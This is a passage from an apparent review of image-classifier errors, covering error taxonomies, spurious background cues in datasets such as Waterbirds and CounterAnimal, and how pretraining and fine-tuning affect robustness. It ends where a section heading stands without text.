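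The fifth step slightly exaggerates that trend because its list contains only pictures that at least one of two very accurate models got wrong. If a weak model fails on a picture of an unusual stove that both of those models recognised, the picture is not on the list, and the error may count as unexplained. The effect must be small, since the list has only 36 pictures.

The mix of errors differs between organisms and artefacts (human-made objects). Fine-grained errors make up as much as 88% of errors on organisms but at most 50% on artefacts, where out-of-vocabulary errors are more common. The researchers suggest this is because ImageNet's classes cover the organisms in its pictures more completely, and because pictures of artefacts are often cluttered with other things. The best human labeller in Vasudevan and colleagues' comparison also did worse on organisms, scoring 95.4% on them and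 99.0% on objects in a sample of 1,000 pictures. The first model scored 97.4% and 98.1%.

Spurious correlations account for up to 15% of the best models' errors on artefacts, where they are the second largest error type. For organisms, the share is much smaller and hardly changes with model accuracy. The program may undercount these errors for organisms, because it detects a spurious cue only if the cue is another ImageNet object. A desk holds many such objects, but an animal's usual surroundings are grass, sand or snow. The program is therefore least able to detect the best-known spurious correlations, such as cows in pastures and polar bears on snow.

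Spurious errors may have become fewer even though their share has risen, since the share also rises when other errors disappear faster. Suppose one model makes 1,000 errors, 50 of them spurious, and a better model makes 300, 45 of them spurious. The share rises from 5% to 15% even though there are fewer spurious errors.

Among equally accurate models, those pretrained on more pictures made fewer unexplained errors and more fine-grained errors. Peychev and colleagues suspect that these models identify the general kind of object even in harder pictures, but miss the exact class. The program explained a much smaller share of errors on ImageNet-A, the set of web photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, and only about half even for the best models.

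### Where the experts and the program disagree

The panel had already sorted the first model's 378 mistakes, so Peychev and colleagues could compare the panel's decisions with the program's. In the table below, the rows are the types the panel chose and the columns are the types the program chose.

| Panel's type | Fine-grained | Out-of-vocabulary | Non-prototypical | Spurious | Unexplained | Total |
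|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 192 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 242 |
| Out-of-vocabulary | 9 | 20 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 54 |
| Non-prototypical | 13 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| Spurious | 10 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 23 | 52 |
| Total | 224 | 49 | 12 | 31 | 62 | 378 |

The program explained 316 of the mistakes and agreed with the panel on 231 of them, or 73.1%. That rate is less impressive than it seems, because the panel had called 217 of the 316 fine-grained, and a program that always answered "fine-grained" would have agreed with it 68.7% of the time. For Greedy Soups, the program matched the panel on 163 of 220 mistakes, and always answering "fine-grained" would have matched it on 161. The 12 agreements on non-prototypical examples are not independent evidence, since the program took its list of those examples from the panel.

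The panel and the program agree least on spurious correlations. The panel found 52, and the program gave the same type to only 7 of them. It left 23 unexplained and called the other 22 fine-grained or out-of-vocabulary. The program called 31 mistakes spurious in total, including those 7. If the two had assigned the label independently, they would still have overlapped on about four mistakes (52 × 31 / 378). Agreement was somewhat better for Greedy Soups, with 8 matches out of 32, where chance would give about three. The program's spurious label carries some information, but far too little to settle an individual case.

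Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The panel used its spurious type partly as a catch-all, while the program required a listed pair and tried the milder types first. Peychev and colleagues re-examined the 85 mistakes that the program and the panel had classified differently, and judged the panel's type clearly better in only 32. They were assessing their own program, so this result calls for some caution. If they were even roughly right, many mistakes fit more than one type reasonably well.

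Neither the panel nor the program altered any pictures to test whether the model's answer would change, so neither established a cause. The results therefore don't show that the program missed 45 real spurious correlations.

A better definition of the types would not solve this. In the hirola example, any of the three causes could have led CLIP to answer "cow". A sorting method that uses only the picture, the correct label and CLIP's answer has the same inputs whichever cause was at work, so it must return the same type. To tell the causes apart, the investigator needs another observation, such as CLIP's answer after the trough is removed from the picture.

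### From types to causes

The types can still suggest which cause to test first.

| Type | Cause to test first | How the type can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Missing recognition knowledge | Blur may hide the mark that separates two species, or the background may tip a close choice |
| Fine-grained, out-of-vocabulary | None of the three; check the label list | The model may not know the object even when its name is available |
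| Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | The type also contains unrelated answers that no visible cue explains |
| Non-prototypical | Difficult image | The model may have learned only the usual form of the class |

The match is poorest for out-of-vocabulary errors, because the fault may lie in the list of labels. With CLIP, an investigator can add "chinchilla" to the list. If the answer changes from "hamster" to "chinchilla", CLIP could already recognize the animal and lacked only the label. The new answer would still be counted as wrong, because the image is labeled "syringe", after another object in the picture, and more knowledge of chinchillas would not fix that error.

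A model may fail on a non-prototypical example because the image is difficult or because the model lacks knowledge. Suppose it misclassifies a puppy. If it can recognise puppies of that breed but this one is half hidden, a clearer photograph should correct the answer. If it has learned the breed only from adult dogs, a sharper picture won't help, but a description or a few labelled pictures of puppies might.

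The largest gap in the scheme is that it has no type for difficult images. Errors on dark or blurred pictures are sorted by the model's wrong answer, so mistaking a badly lit wolf for a husky looks like a fine-grained error, while mistaking it for a rock may look like a spurious one. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that they focused more on systematic errors, partly caused by how ImageNet's labels work, than on what makes a particular picture hard. An investigator should therefore record light, blur, object size and obstruction separately for each error, whatever its type.

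No type covers missing factual knowledge either. If a model confuses two lookalike snakes from different continents, the error is classified as fine-grained whether the model failed to detect a difference in their scales or failed to use a location attached to the photograph.

### Language models as judges

Classifiers that answer in free text need a more flexible way of sorting answers, and several recent studies use a language model for part of this. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 multimodal language models on ten datasets without giving them a list of classes. A small language model judged whether each answer fitted the label, and a second program measured how close the two were in meaning. These two measures sorted the answers into four groups. For a picture of a pug, "pug" is correct and specific, "dog" is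 correct but generic, "pomeranian" is wrong but specific, and "sofa" is wrong and generic.

Many of the answers in the last group seem to be reasonable, even though they look wildly wrong. Conti and colleagues ran a separate image-tagging model on the pictures and found that between 30% and 60% of these answers, depending on the classifier, closely matched something the tagger had detected. These figures are estimates because the tagger can also be wrong. If a classifier answers "sofa" and the picture does contain a sofa, the problem lies with the question or with the image having only one label.

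A model that gives a "correct but generic" answer, such as "dog", may still know the breed. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model, on images of flowers, food and pets. A language model sorted the answers into six categories, from "wrong" and "abstain" up to "more specific" than the label. On a single attempt, 38.1% of the answers were as specific as the label and 39.4% were generic. Keeping the best of 64 attempts raised the share as specific as the label to 63.4%.

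They took this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. Some of the gain could be luck, though, because the method uses the answer key to choose the best attempt. A model that guessed the right breed once in 50 attempts would get it at least once in 64 attempts for 73% of pictures. Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained the model on pictures of birds alone to give more specific answers, then tested it again on the flowers, food and pets. On a single attempt, 63.4% of its answers were now as specific as the label, and the share of wrong answers hardly changed. Pictures of birds could not have taught it the names of flowers, so it must have known many of them already.

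In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) asked GPT-4o to sort the failures of two models at answering questions about pictures and writing captions. The three main categories were missing a prominent object, describing the right object wrongly, and giving an answer that suits a typical scene but not this one. GPT-4o was told to choose the failure that, if corrected alone, would make the answer right. This is close to how an experiment would identify a cause, but GPT-4o received only text and never saw the pictures, so it had to guess what each correction would do. An earlier set of keyword rules had attributed every caption failure to a missed object. GPT-4o did so for only 17.2% of the larger model's failures and 46.6% of the smaller one's, excluding those outside the three main categories. No person checked a sample, so we can't tell from the study how often either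 method was right.

Comparing the judge's labels with people's is a useful but limited check. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which studies how multimodal models handle text presented as an image, human and model annotators sorted a sample of 50 errors by root cause. All three annotators chose the same category 68.2% of the time, and the disagreements mostly involved categories without a clear boundary between them. High agreement would show that the annotators understood the categories in the same way, but they could still agree on the wrong cause.

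The categories also vary between studies. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), GPT-4.5 sorted 124 spurious correlations into categories, and the researchers reviewed its choices by hand. One category, "visual resemblance", covers cases where a model mistakes one object for another that looks similar. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel would have called many such errors fine-grained. The share of errors due to "spurious correlation" is therefore comparable between studies only if they define that category the same way.

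*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) uses follow-up questions to separate failures that look identical in a model's description of a picture. When the description left out an important object, the researchers asked the model whether it could see anything near a particular landmark in the scene. If it could not, they recorded a detection error. If it could, they asked it to name the object. A wrong name meant a recognition error, and a right one meant that the model had recognised the object but left it out of the description. However, the follow-up questions may also help the model by indicating where to look.

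## Why pretraining can leave spurious correlations in place

Some of these errors occur because a model has learned to answer from an object's surroundings. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the average loss on the training pictures is small. The loss on one picture is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label. In the notation of *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of the subject, training looks for

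$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, 𝓛 is the loss, and the average is over training pictures x with labels y. Using any feature that helps predict the label on the training pictures lowers the loss, whether the feature is part of the object, such as a bird's beak, or part of the background, such as the lake behind the bird.

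A well-known example is Pascal VOC 2007, an older image collection in which many horse pictures carry the same watermark. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), a network based its answer on the watermark in one horse picture and on the rider in another, rather than on the horse. The watermark is probably easier to learn than the horse because it looks much the same each time, while horses vary in colour, pose and size.

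### The Waterbirds training set

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean. The classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, land and water, make four groups. The paper reports 4,795 training pictures in total and 56 in the smallest group. The commonly used counts for the other three groups are consistent with both figures and the 95% share.

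| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

A model that uses only the background classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 pictures correctly, or 95%. It misclassifies every landbird over water and every waterbird on land, so its accuracy is 0% in two of the four groups.

The counts also help explain why a model may stop after learning to use the background. A model that predicts only from how common each kind of bird is has an average loss of 0.54. The best model that uses only the background has a loss of 0.17, so a model can remove more than two-thirds of the loss without learning what the birds look like.

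Once the model has learned the background, the pictures that fit the pattern have less influence on training. In each training step, a picture pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. An untrained model gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so each picture starts with a push of about 0.5. After learning the background, the model gives "landbird" a probability of 3,498/3,554, or 98.4%, whenever it detects land, so the push from each landbird on land falls to 0.016, about a thirtieth of what it was. These pictures make up 73% of the set and could have taught the model what landbirds look like, but they now have almost no effect on it. Half of the remaining push comes from the 240 exceptions.

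This argument depends on the model learning the background first. That is likely, because a lake is a large patch of fairly uniform colour, while a gull differs from a landbird in smaller details such as the bill and feet. Sagawa and colleagues' results fit this order. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, meaning they continued its training on the Waterbirds pictures.

| Passes through the training set | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
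|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 300 | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |

After one pass through the training data, the network scored almost the same as would a model that uses only the background. After 300 passes, it classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it still misclassified 40% of new pictures in its worst group. It had probably memorised some of the exceptions individually instead of learning what they had in common.

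For the test averages in the table, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the test set, so a model that used only the background would average 50% without the weighting. The weighting brings its average back to 95%.

Pretraining did not prevent the network from learning to rely on the background. But Sagawa and colleagues didn't also train a network from scratch, so their experiment can't show how much worse the result would have been without pretraining.

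### New kinds of picture and biased training data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) made that comparison in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They distinguish two reasons why a model may fail on pictures from a new source. It may be unable to extrapolate, for example when it was trained only on daytime photographs and has to classify pictures taken at night. Or the training data may have been biased. If 90% of the cats in the training pictures were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, a model may fail when the proportions are reversed, even though the training data included some cats outdoors and some dogs indoors.

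A shift to the night pictures is out-of-support, because such pictures could not reasonably have come from the training data. The reversal of indoor and outdoor animals is in-support, because every new picture could have come from the training data and only the frequencies have changed. A test set of waterbirds on land is also in-support, but only barely, since the training set has just 56 such pictures.

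Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose we describe each bird picture with three numbers: how much the bird looks like a waterbird, how much water there is, and how dark the picture is. All the training pictures were taken in daylight, so the third number is always zero. Each training step changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the weight on darkness never moves from where it started. The other two weights end up at the values that best fit the training data, wherever they started. In general,

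$$\hat{w} = w^{*}_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

where ŵ holds the final weights and w*_ref is the part that the training data fixes. The last term is the part of the starting weights that lies outside the range of variation in the training data. Pretraining supplies the starting weights, so it can help with night pictures. It makes no difference to a waterbird on land in daylight.

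The proof requires the loss to have a minimum, which it doesn't if the model can classify every training picture correctly, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 did. A deep network also learns its features as it trains, while the three numbers in the example are fixed. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect a pattern in real classifiers, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked for in experiments.

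To measure it, they needed to separate robustness from general accuracy, since a better model usually scores higher on every test set. Models trained from scratch tend to fall on a line when their accuracy on new pictures is plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones, after a standard rescaling. Effective robustness is the distance above that line:

$$\text{ER}(M) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(M) - \Phi\big(\hat{a}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(M)) + \hat{b}\big)$$

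Acc_ref is accuracy on pictures like the training data, and Acc_shift is accuracy on the new pictures. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used for the rescaling, and â and b̂ define the line. If models trained from scratch that score 80% on ImageNet usually score 68% on another test set, a pretrained model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on the other set has an effective robustness of 7 points.

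Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet to fit a line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on each of several other datasets. They then compared 55 pretrained models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet against these lines. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes, some were far above the line. On ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, the best was only 1.80 points above it. The largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and had been pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

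#### Four artificial shifts

They next altered ImageNet itself in four ways, so that they would know what kind of shift they had created.

| Change | Training pictures | Test pictures | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Class frequency | 500 classes are rare and 500 common | The frequencies are reversed | In-support |
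| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, CLIP and AugReg, using several standard methods. Effective robustness was substantial for the two out-of-support shifts and close to zero for the two in-support ones. In the spurious tint case, which matters most here, fine-tuning CLIP on tinted pictures left it about as dependent on the tint as a network trained from scratch with the same accuracy, even though CLIP had learned from 400 million ordinary pictures.

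The pretrained models did gain some robustness in one case, when 90% of the training pictures, rather than half, had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pictures with a random tint had become so rare that recognising them partly required extrapolation. The same could apply to Waterbirds, where only 5% of the birds have the wrong background.

#### Real test sets and biased photographs

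Real test sets usually mix both kinds of shift, so the researchers split each of three test sets into two parts. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from pictures in the test set, and used its output to decide which pictures could plausibly have come from ImageNet. On the drawings in ImageNet Sketch and the paintings, sculptures and cartoons in ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the pictures that looked unlike ImageNet than on the rest. The gap shrank but remained after the researchers matched the two parts for difficulty.

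The evidence from these sets is weaker than that from the tints. Only 162 of the 50,889 drawings and 588 of the 30,000 pictures in ImageNet-R counted as resembling ImageNet. We also don't know whether spurious cues caused the errors on those pictures. On ImageNetV2, pretraining gave little benefit either on the pictures that resemble ImageNet or on those that don't, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues think the pictures in this set may be harder. If so, pretraining also doesn't reliably fix errors caused by difficult pictures.

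They tested a known bias with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A CLIP model fine-tuned to recognise blond hair had hardly better worst-group accuracy than would be expected of a model trained from scratch with the same overall accuracy. Pretraining didn't stop CLIP from using gender to predict hair colour.

In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used satellite images from different regions, training on those from 2002 to 2012 and testing on those from 2016 and 2017. They tried starting from a pretrained CLIP network and, separately, retraining only the final layer on data that gave each region equal weight. Both changes helped, but they mostly corrected errors on different images. Using them together corrected most of the errors that either had corrected alone. This is what we would expect if pretraining helps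 a model cope with later years and balanced data helps it cope with neglected regions.

### When better pretraining raises worst-group accuracy

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that more pretraining data or a larger model can't by itself overcome bias in the fine-tuning data. Several of the results that seem more favourable to pretraining are compatible with this conclusion.

One difference is the measure used, since worst-group accuracy can rise without any gain in effective robustness. Suppose a model trained from scratch scores 90% on average and 40% in its worst group, and the line predicts that a model with an average of 95% will score 60% in that group. A pretrained model with exactly those predicted scores improves worst-group accuracy by 20 points but has zero effective robustness. It is the better model to use, but it shows no less dependence on the cue than its average accuracy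 suggests.

The data also differ. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that robustness after fine-tuning depended most on the number of pretraining pictures and little on other properties of the pretraining data, such as the choice of classes. Their tests included camera-trap pictures from new locations. Handling new locations requires at least some extrapolation, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues would predict a benefit from pretraining.

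Pretraining can also help a model generalise from the few training examples that contradict a spurious correlation. Tu and others, whose research Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss, found that this was why pretrained language models coped better with spurious correlations. It may also be why the pretrained models did better with the 90% tint. Pretraining would not help in this way if the training data contained no such examples.

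Sagawa and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. They fine-tuned the same pretrained network on the same Waterbirds pictures again, this time minimising the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. After one pass through the pictures, worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 6.7% when they minimised the average. The network could evidently learn quickly to recognise a waterbird on land, but minimising the average loss did little to encourage this because the background was enough to classify 95% of the pictures. Fine-tuning changed every layer, so the experiment doesn't prove that the necessary features came from pretraining, but one pass through 4,795 pictures would be little training for learning them from scratch.

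Robustness also depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started from a CLIP model that could already classify ImageNet pictures and varied how long and how strongly they trained it on the tinted ones. With very light training, CLIP kept substantial effective robustness even to the spurious tint. But it was generally less accurate than with heavier training, both on pictures like the training ones and on the new ones, so light training was not a better choice overall. Another method combines the fine-tuned model with the original, which can reduce the effect of the bias because the original never learned from the biased pictures.

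So the two positions hardly conflict. A pretrained model may have good features for recognising a bird, and fine-tuning may still teach it to classify birds by the background. An investigator who has kept the original model can run it on the images the fine-tuned model got wrong. If CLIP recognised waterbirds on land before fine-tuning but fails on them afterwards, the fine-tuning data are the first place to look.

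### How a cue can enter during pretraining

If the original model also fails, it may have learned the cue in pretraining. CLIP is trained to match each picture with its own caption, so it can learn to use any feature that makes matching easier. If the caption is "a polar bear on the ice", the ice helps as much as the bear. Ice would help even if the caption mentioned only the bear, because few of the other captions in the batch would belong to icy pictures. The text vector for "polar bear" may then move closer to the vectors for pictures of ice and snow, which could be why one CLIP model recognised polar bears less often on grass.

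Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, investigated cues of this kind in models trained without class labels. They used a method called BiLRP to explain why a model gives two pictures similar feature vectors. BiLRP measures the similarity as the dot product of the two vectors, then works backwards through the network to divide that number among pairs of regions, one from each picture. If two pictures of garbage trucks get similar vectors, BiLRP can show whether the similarity comes from the trucks or from something else in both pictures.

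For CLIP, part of it came from a text logo in the corner of both pictures. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from pictures alone, relied on the trucks. In pictures of people with fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly to the fish, and CLIP responded to faces in particular.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training tasks. CLIP has to match pictures with their captions, and detecting logos and faces helps it do so. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to give similar vectors to two random crops of the same photograph, with the colours altered. A person in the middle of the photograph will appear in most crops, so the models can match the crops by detecting the person, without representing the fish.

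The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's feature vectors and tested it on pictures where the cue no longer helped. For the truck test, they pasted the logo onto every picture. For the fish test, they kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes. The last row shows the results for a network of the same design that learned from class labels.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only with people |
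|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck results are more convincing than the fish results because the truck pictures differ only in the logo. CLIP lost 4.5 points and the other models lost at most 0.6, so the logo can't have hidden much of the trucks. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text raised CLIP's accuracy with the logo to 85.0%. The fish results compare different sets of pictures, so some of the drop may come from the second set being harder. The network trained on labels lost 2.0 points on that set and CLIP lost slightly more, 2.7, but Barlow Twins lost 7.5.

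A cue from pretraining can combine with bias in the later data, as a medical example shows. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using feature vectors from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. The X-rays came from a large older collection with no COVID cases and a smaller one with both positive and negative cases. Accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 88.6%. The classifier was right on all the test X-rays from the older collection, but it misclassified 40% of the 25 negative cases from the smaller one as COVID.

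BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays to written annotations on the scans. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, attributes this reliance on text to the original CLIP. The COVID task's data also made the problem worse because every positive case came from the mixed collection, so anything typical of that collection helped to predict the disease.

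Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such effects come less from the data than from the model and its training objective. Different models relied on different cues in the same truck pictures, which supports their argument. But CLIP also learned from different pictures than SimCLR and Barlow Twins did, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the objective. The X-ray case depended on both a model that responded strongly to text and a dataset in which text was informative.

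Fine-tuning on labeled pictures can leave unwanted cues from pretraining in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Salman and others in which a network pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Only ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, but the fine-tuned network was still highly sensitive to tennis balls in a picture, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not. We would expect this from the theorem about logistic regression, because if no tennis balls appear in the fine-tuning data, nothing there changes how the network responds to them. This property lets pretraining help with night pictures, but it can also preserve an unwanted cue.

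Multimodal language models can also report an absent object because its usual surroundings are present. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, an older open model, on pictures without the object. The model reported the object in 61.2% of pictures that showed only a background, and in 64.8% of pictures from which an editing program had removed it. The researchers suggest, without claiming to have found a unique cause, that the correlation comes from objects and settings that often appear together in the training data, and that the way the model learns to connect pictures with words determines whether it uses this correlation as a shortcut.

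### Whether larger models rely less on cues

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) provides the most extensive evidence on scale, comparing 194 public vision-language models from 16 families, trained on 24 datasets. One of its tests, UrbanCars, uses images in which both the background and an accompanying object are linked to the type of car. Where models differed only in size, the larger ones scored 2.6% higher on ImageNet on average, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2% lower. Choosing the larger model for its ImageNet score could therefore mean choosing one that depends more on the surroundings.

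The training data predicted worst-group accuracy better. Models trained on more images tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a correlation of 0.41 when the test involved more than one cue. Models trained on curated collections also had up to 25% higher worst-group accuracy than models trained on unfiltered collections of the same size. The finding about quantity agrees with Ramanujan and colleagues, but it is less certain than the one about model size, because a correlation of 0.41 leaves most of the variation unexplained and models with more training data often differ in other ways.

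## Measuring how much a classifier relies on a suspected cue

To establish whether a particular classifier relies on a particular cue, an investigator needs a test that changes the cue and as little else as possible, which a comparison of 194 models can't provide. Researchers use four such tests, and the table shows how each would work for the hirola that CLIP labelled "cow", where the suspected cue is the water trough.

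| Test | Positive result | What it proves | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare pictures with and without the cue | CLIP is right less often on hirolas beside troughs | Accuracy is lower where there is a trough | The two groups also differ in light, distance or pose |
| Show the cue without the object | CLIP answers "cow" for a trough with no animal | A trough is enough to produce the label | Traces of an animal remain, or no other label on the list fits better |
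| Replace the cue and keep the object | CLIP answers "hirola" once grass replaces the trough | The edit changed the answer | The edit also altered the animal or left artefacts |
| Crop the object out of its scene | CLIP answers "hirola" for the animal alone | Something about the crop changed the answer | The animal became larger, or other objects disappeared |

Showing the model the trough alone gives limited evidence that it relies on the trough, because it may associate troughs with cattle but still classify by the animal whenever one is visible. To find out whether the trough affects the answer for a hirola, the investigator has to keep the hirola in the picture.

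### CounterAnimal and the comparison of backgrounds

Comparing groups is the test that takes the least work, since the photographs don't need editing. Wang and colleagues used this method to build CounterAnimal, the dataset with the polar bears on snow and grass. They searched iNaturalist, a wildlife photo-sharing website, for animals on ImageNet's class list and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed unclear pictures by hand, including those in which the animal was small or mostly hidden, and labelled the rest by background, such as snow, grass, water or sky.

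One CLIP model then classified the photographs, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet names. The researchers kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background where the model was most accurate went into the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was least accurate went into the "hard" group. The easy group has 7,174 photographs and the hard group has 5,926.

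The gap was larger for vultures than for polar bears, where it was about 27 points. The same model recognised 87.76% of vultures against the sky and 41.84% of those in trees. But a vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched. Because the pose changes along with the background, the comparison doesn't show which of them matters.

Choosing the backgrounds by one model's mistakes also exaggerates that model's gap, because the worst of several backgrounds will look bad partly by chance. The model used to choose the backgrounds lost 30.2 points between the easy and hard groups, while CLIP models of the same design trained on other datasets lost between 22.2 and 24.2. The other models' results are therefore more reliable.

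Wang and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet's labels lost less accuracy than CLIP models, although earlier tests had suggested that CLIP models were more robust. The table pairs models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
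| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

In each pair the ImageNet model has the smaller drop, but the difference ranges from about half a point to five points. The test also favours ImageNet models, because a CLIP model's failures determined which backgrounds it includes. The results are good evidence that CLIP has learned cues that tests designed around ImageNet miss, but much weaker evidence that ImageNet models rely on fewer cues overall. The ImageNet models still lose between 8 and 20 points, so either they have learned some of the same cues or the hard photographs are harder to classify for other reasons.

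Larger CLIP models did better. Among those trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion pictures with captions, the drop shrank from 24.2 points for the smallest model to 10.6 for the largest. This seems to conflict with the UrbanCars results, where larger models had lower worst-group accuracy. Some of the shrinkage is probably because better models make fewer errors in general, though Wang and colleagues report that the finding holds after correcting for general accuracy. A more likely explanation for the conflict is that the effect of model size depends on the cue. The two studies agree more about training data, since both found an advantage for curated collections.

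Wang and colleagues also tested two early multimodal language models, giving them 20 candidate labels for each picture. LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.1% on the easy photographs and 30.1% on the hard ones, losing a quarter of its accuracy on the easy ones. This drop is not safely comparable with CLIP's larger one, because the paper reports the same CLIP scores for 20 candidate labels as for 1,000, which looks like a mistake.

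### How much of the gap comes from the background

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) argues that background explains only a small part of the errors on CounterAnimal. Its evidence comes from a method that estimates which regions of a picture led CLIP to its answer.

CLIP's image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. The method sorts these patches into seven groups with similar vectors, which tend to follow the contents of the picture: the animal, the water, the bank. It then prevents CLIP from using one group at a time and records how far the match between picture and label falls. If v is the normal image vector, v₋ₖ the vector without group k, and t the text vector of the label, the weight of group k is

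$$w_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\sum_j \Delta_j}, \qquad \Delta_k = \cos(v,t) - \cos(v_{-k},t)$$

For each misclassified picture, the researchers computed these weights for CLIP's wrong label. They outlined the object with a segmentation program and counted the error as background-driven if the important regions matched the background better than the object. For the remaining errors, they used GPT-4o to judge from the two class names whether the classes look alike, and if so, they counted the error as fine-grained.

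The segmentation is fairly reliable. On 12,419 ImageNet pictures, the program's outlines overlapped the existing ones with an average score of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The weights also identify regions that affect CLIP's predictions, since covering the highest-ranked pixels with noise reduced its accuracy faster than with any of the other methods tested.

The CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. Across the whole set, 60.4% of errors were fine-grained, such as labeling a jaguar "cheetah". The method also found correct answers that relied on the background. For example, CLIP identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the water.

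Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that the background drives nearly the same share of errors in both groups, but the hard group has more errors. Background-driven errors rise from about 2.0% of photographs in the easier group to 3.4% in the hard group. That 1.4-point rise is roughly a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups.

A tenth is probably too low. The method examines the evidence for the wrong answer, so, like Peychev and colleagues' sorting program, it can't detect a missing cue. It works well when CLIP labels a car standing in water as a ship, because the weight falls on the water and the sky. But when CLIP labels a polar bear on grass as a Samoyed, a white dog, the weight falls on the white fur and the error counts as fine-grained. Such errors should be common in CounterAnimal's hard group, which consists of animals away from their usual background.

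The method also may not hide a region completely. *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking the patches in every layer of the encoder, but its supplement states that they are blocked only in the last layer. If the supplement is correct, the patches on the animal may already contain information from its surroundings by then, because each layer mixes information between patches.

### Changing the background and keeping the object

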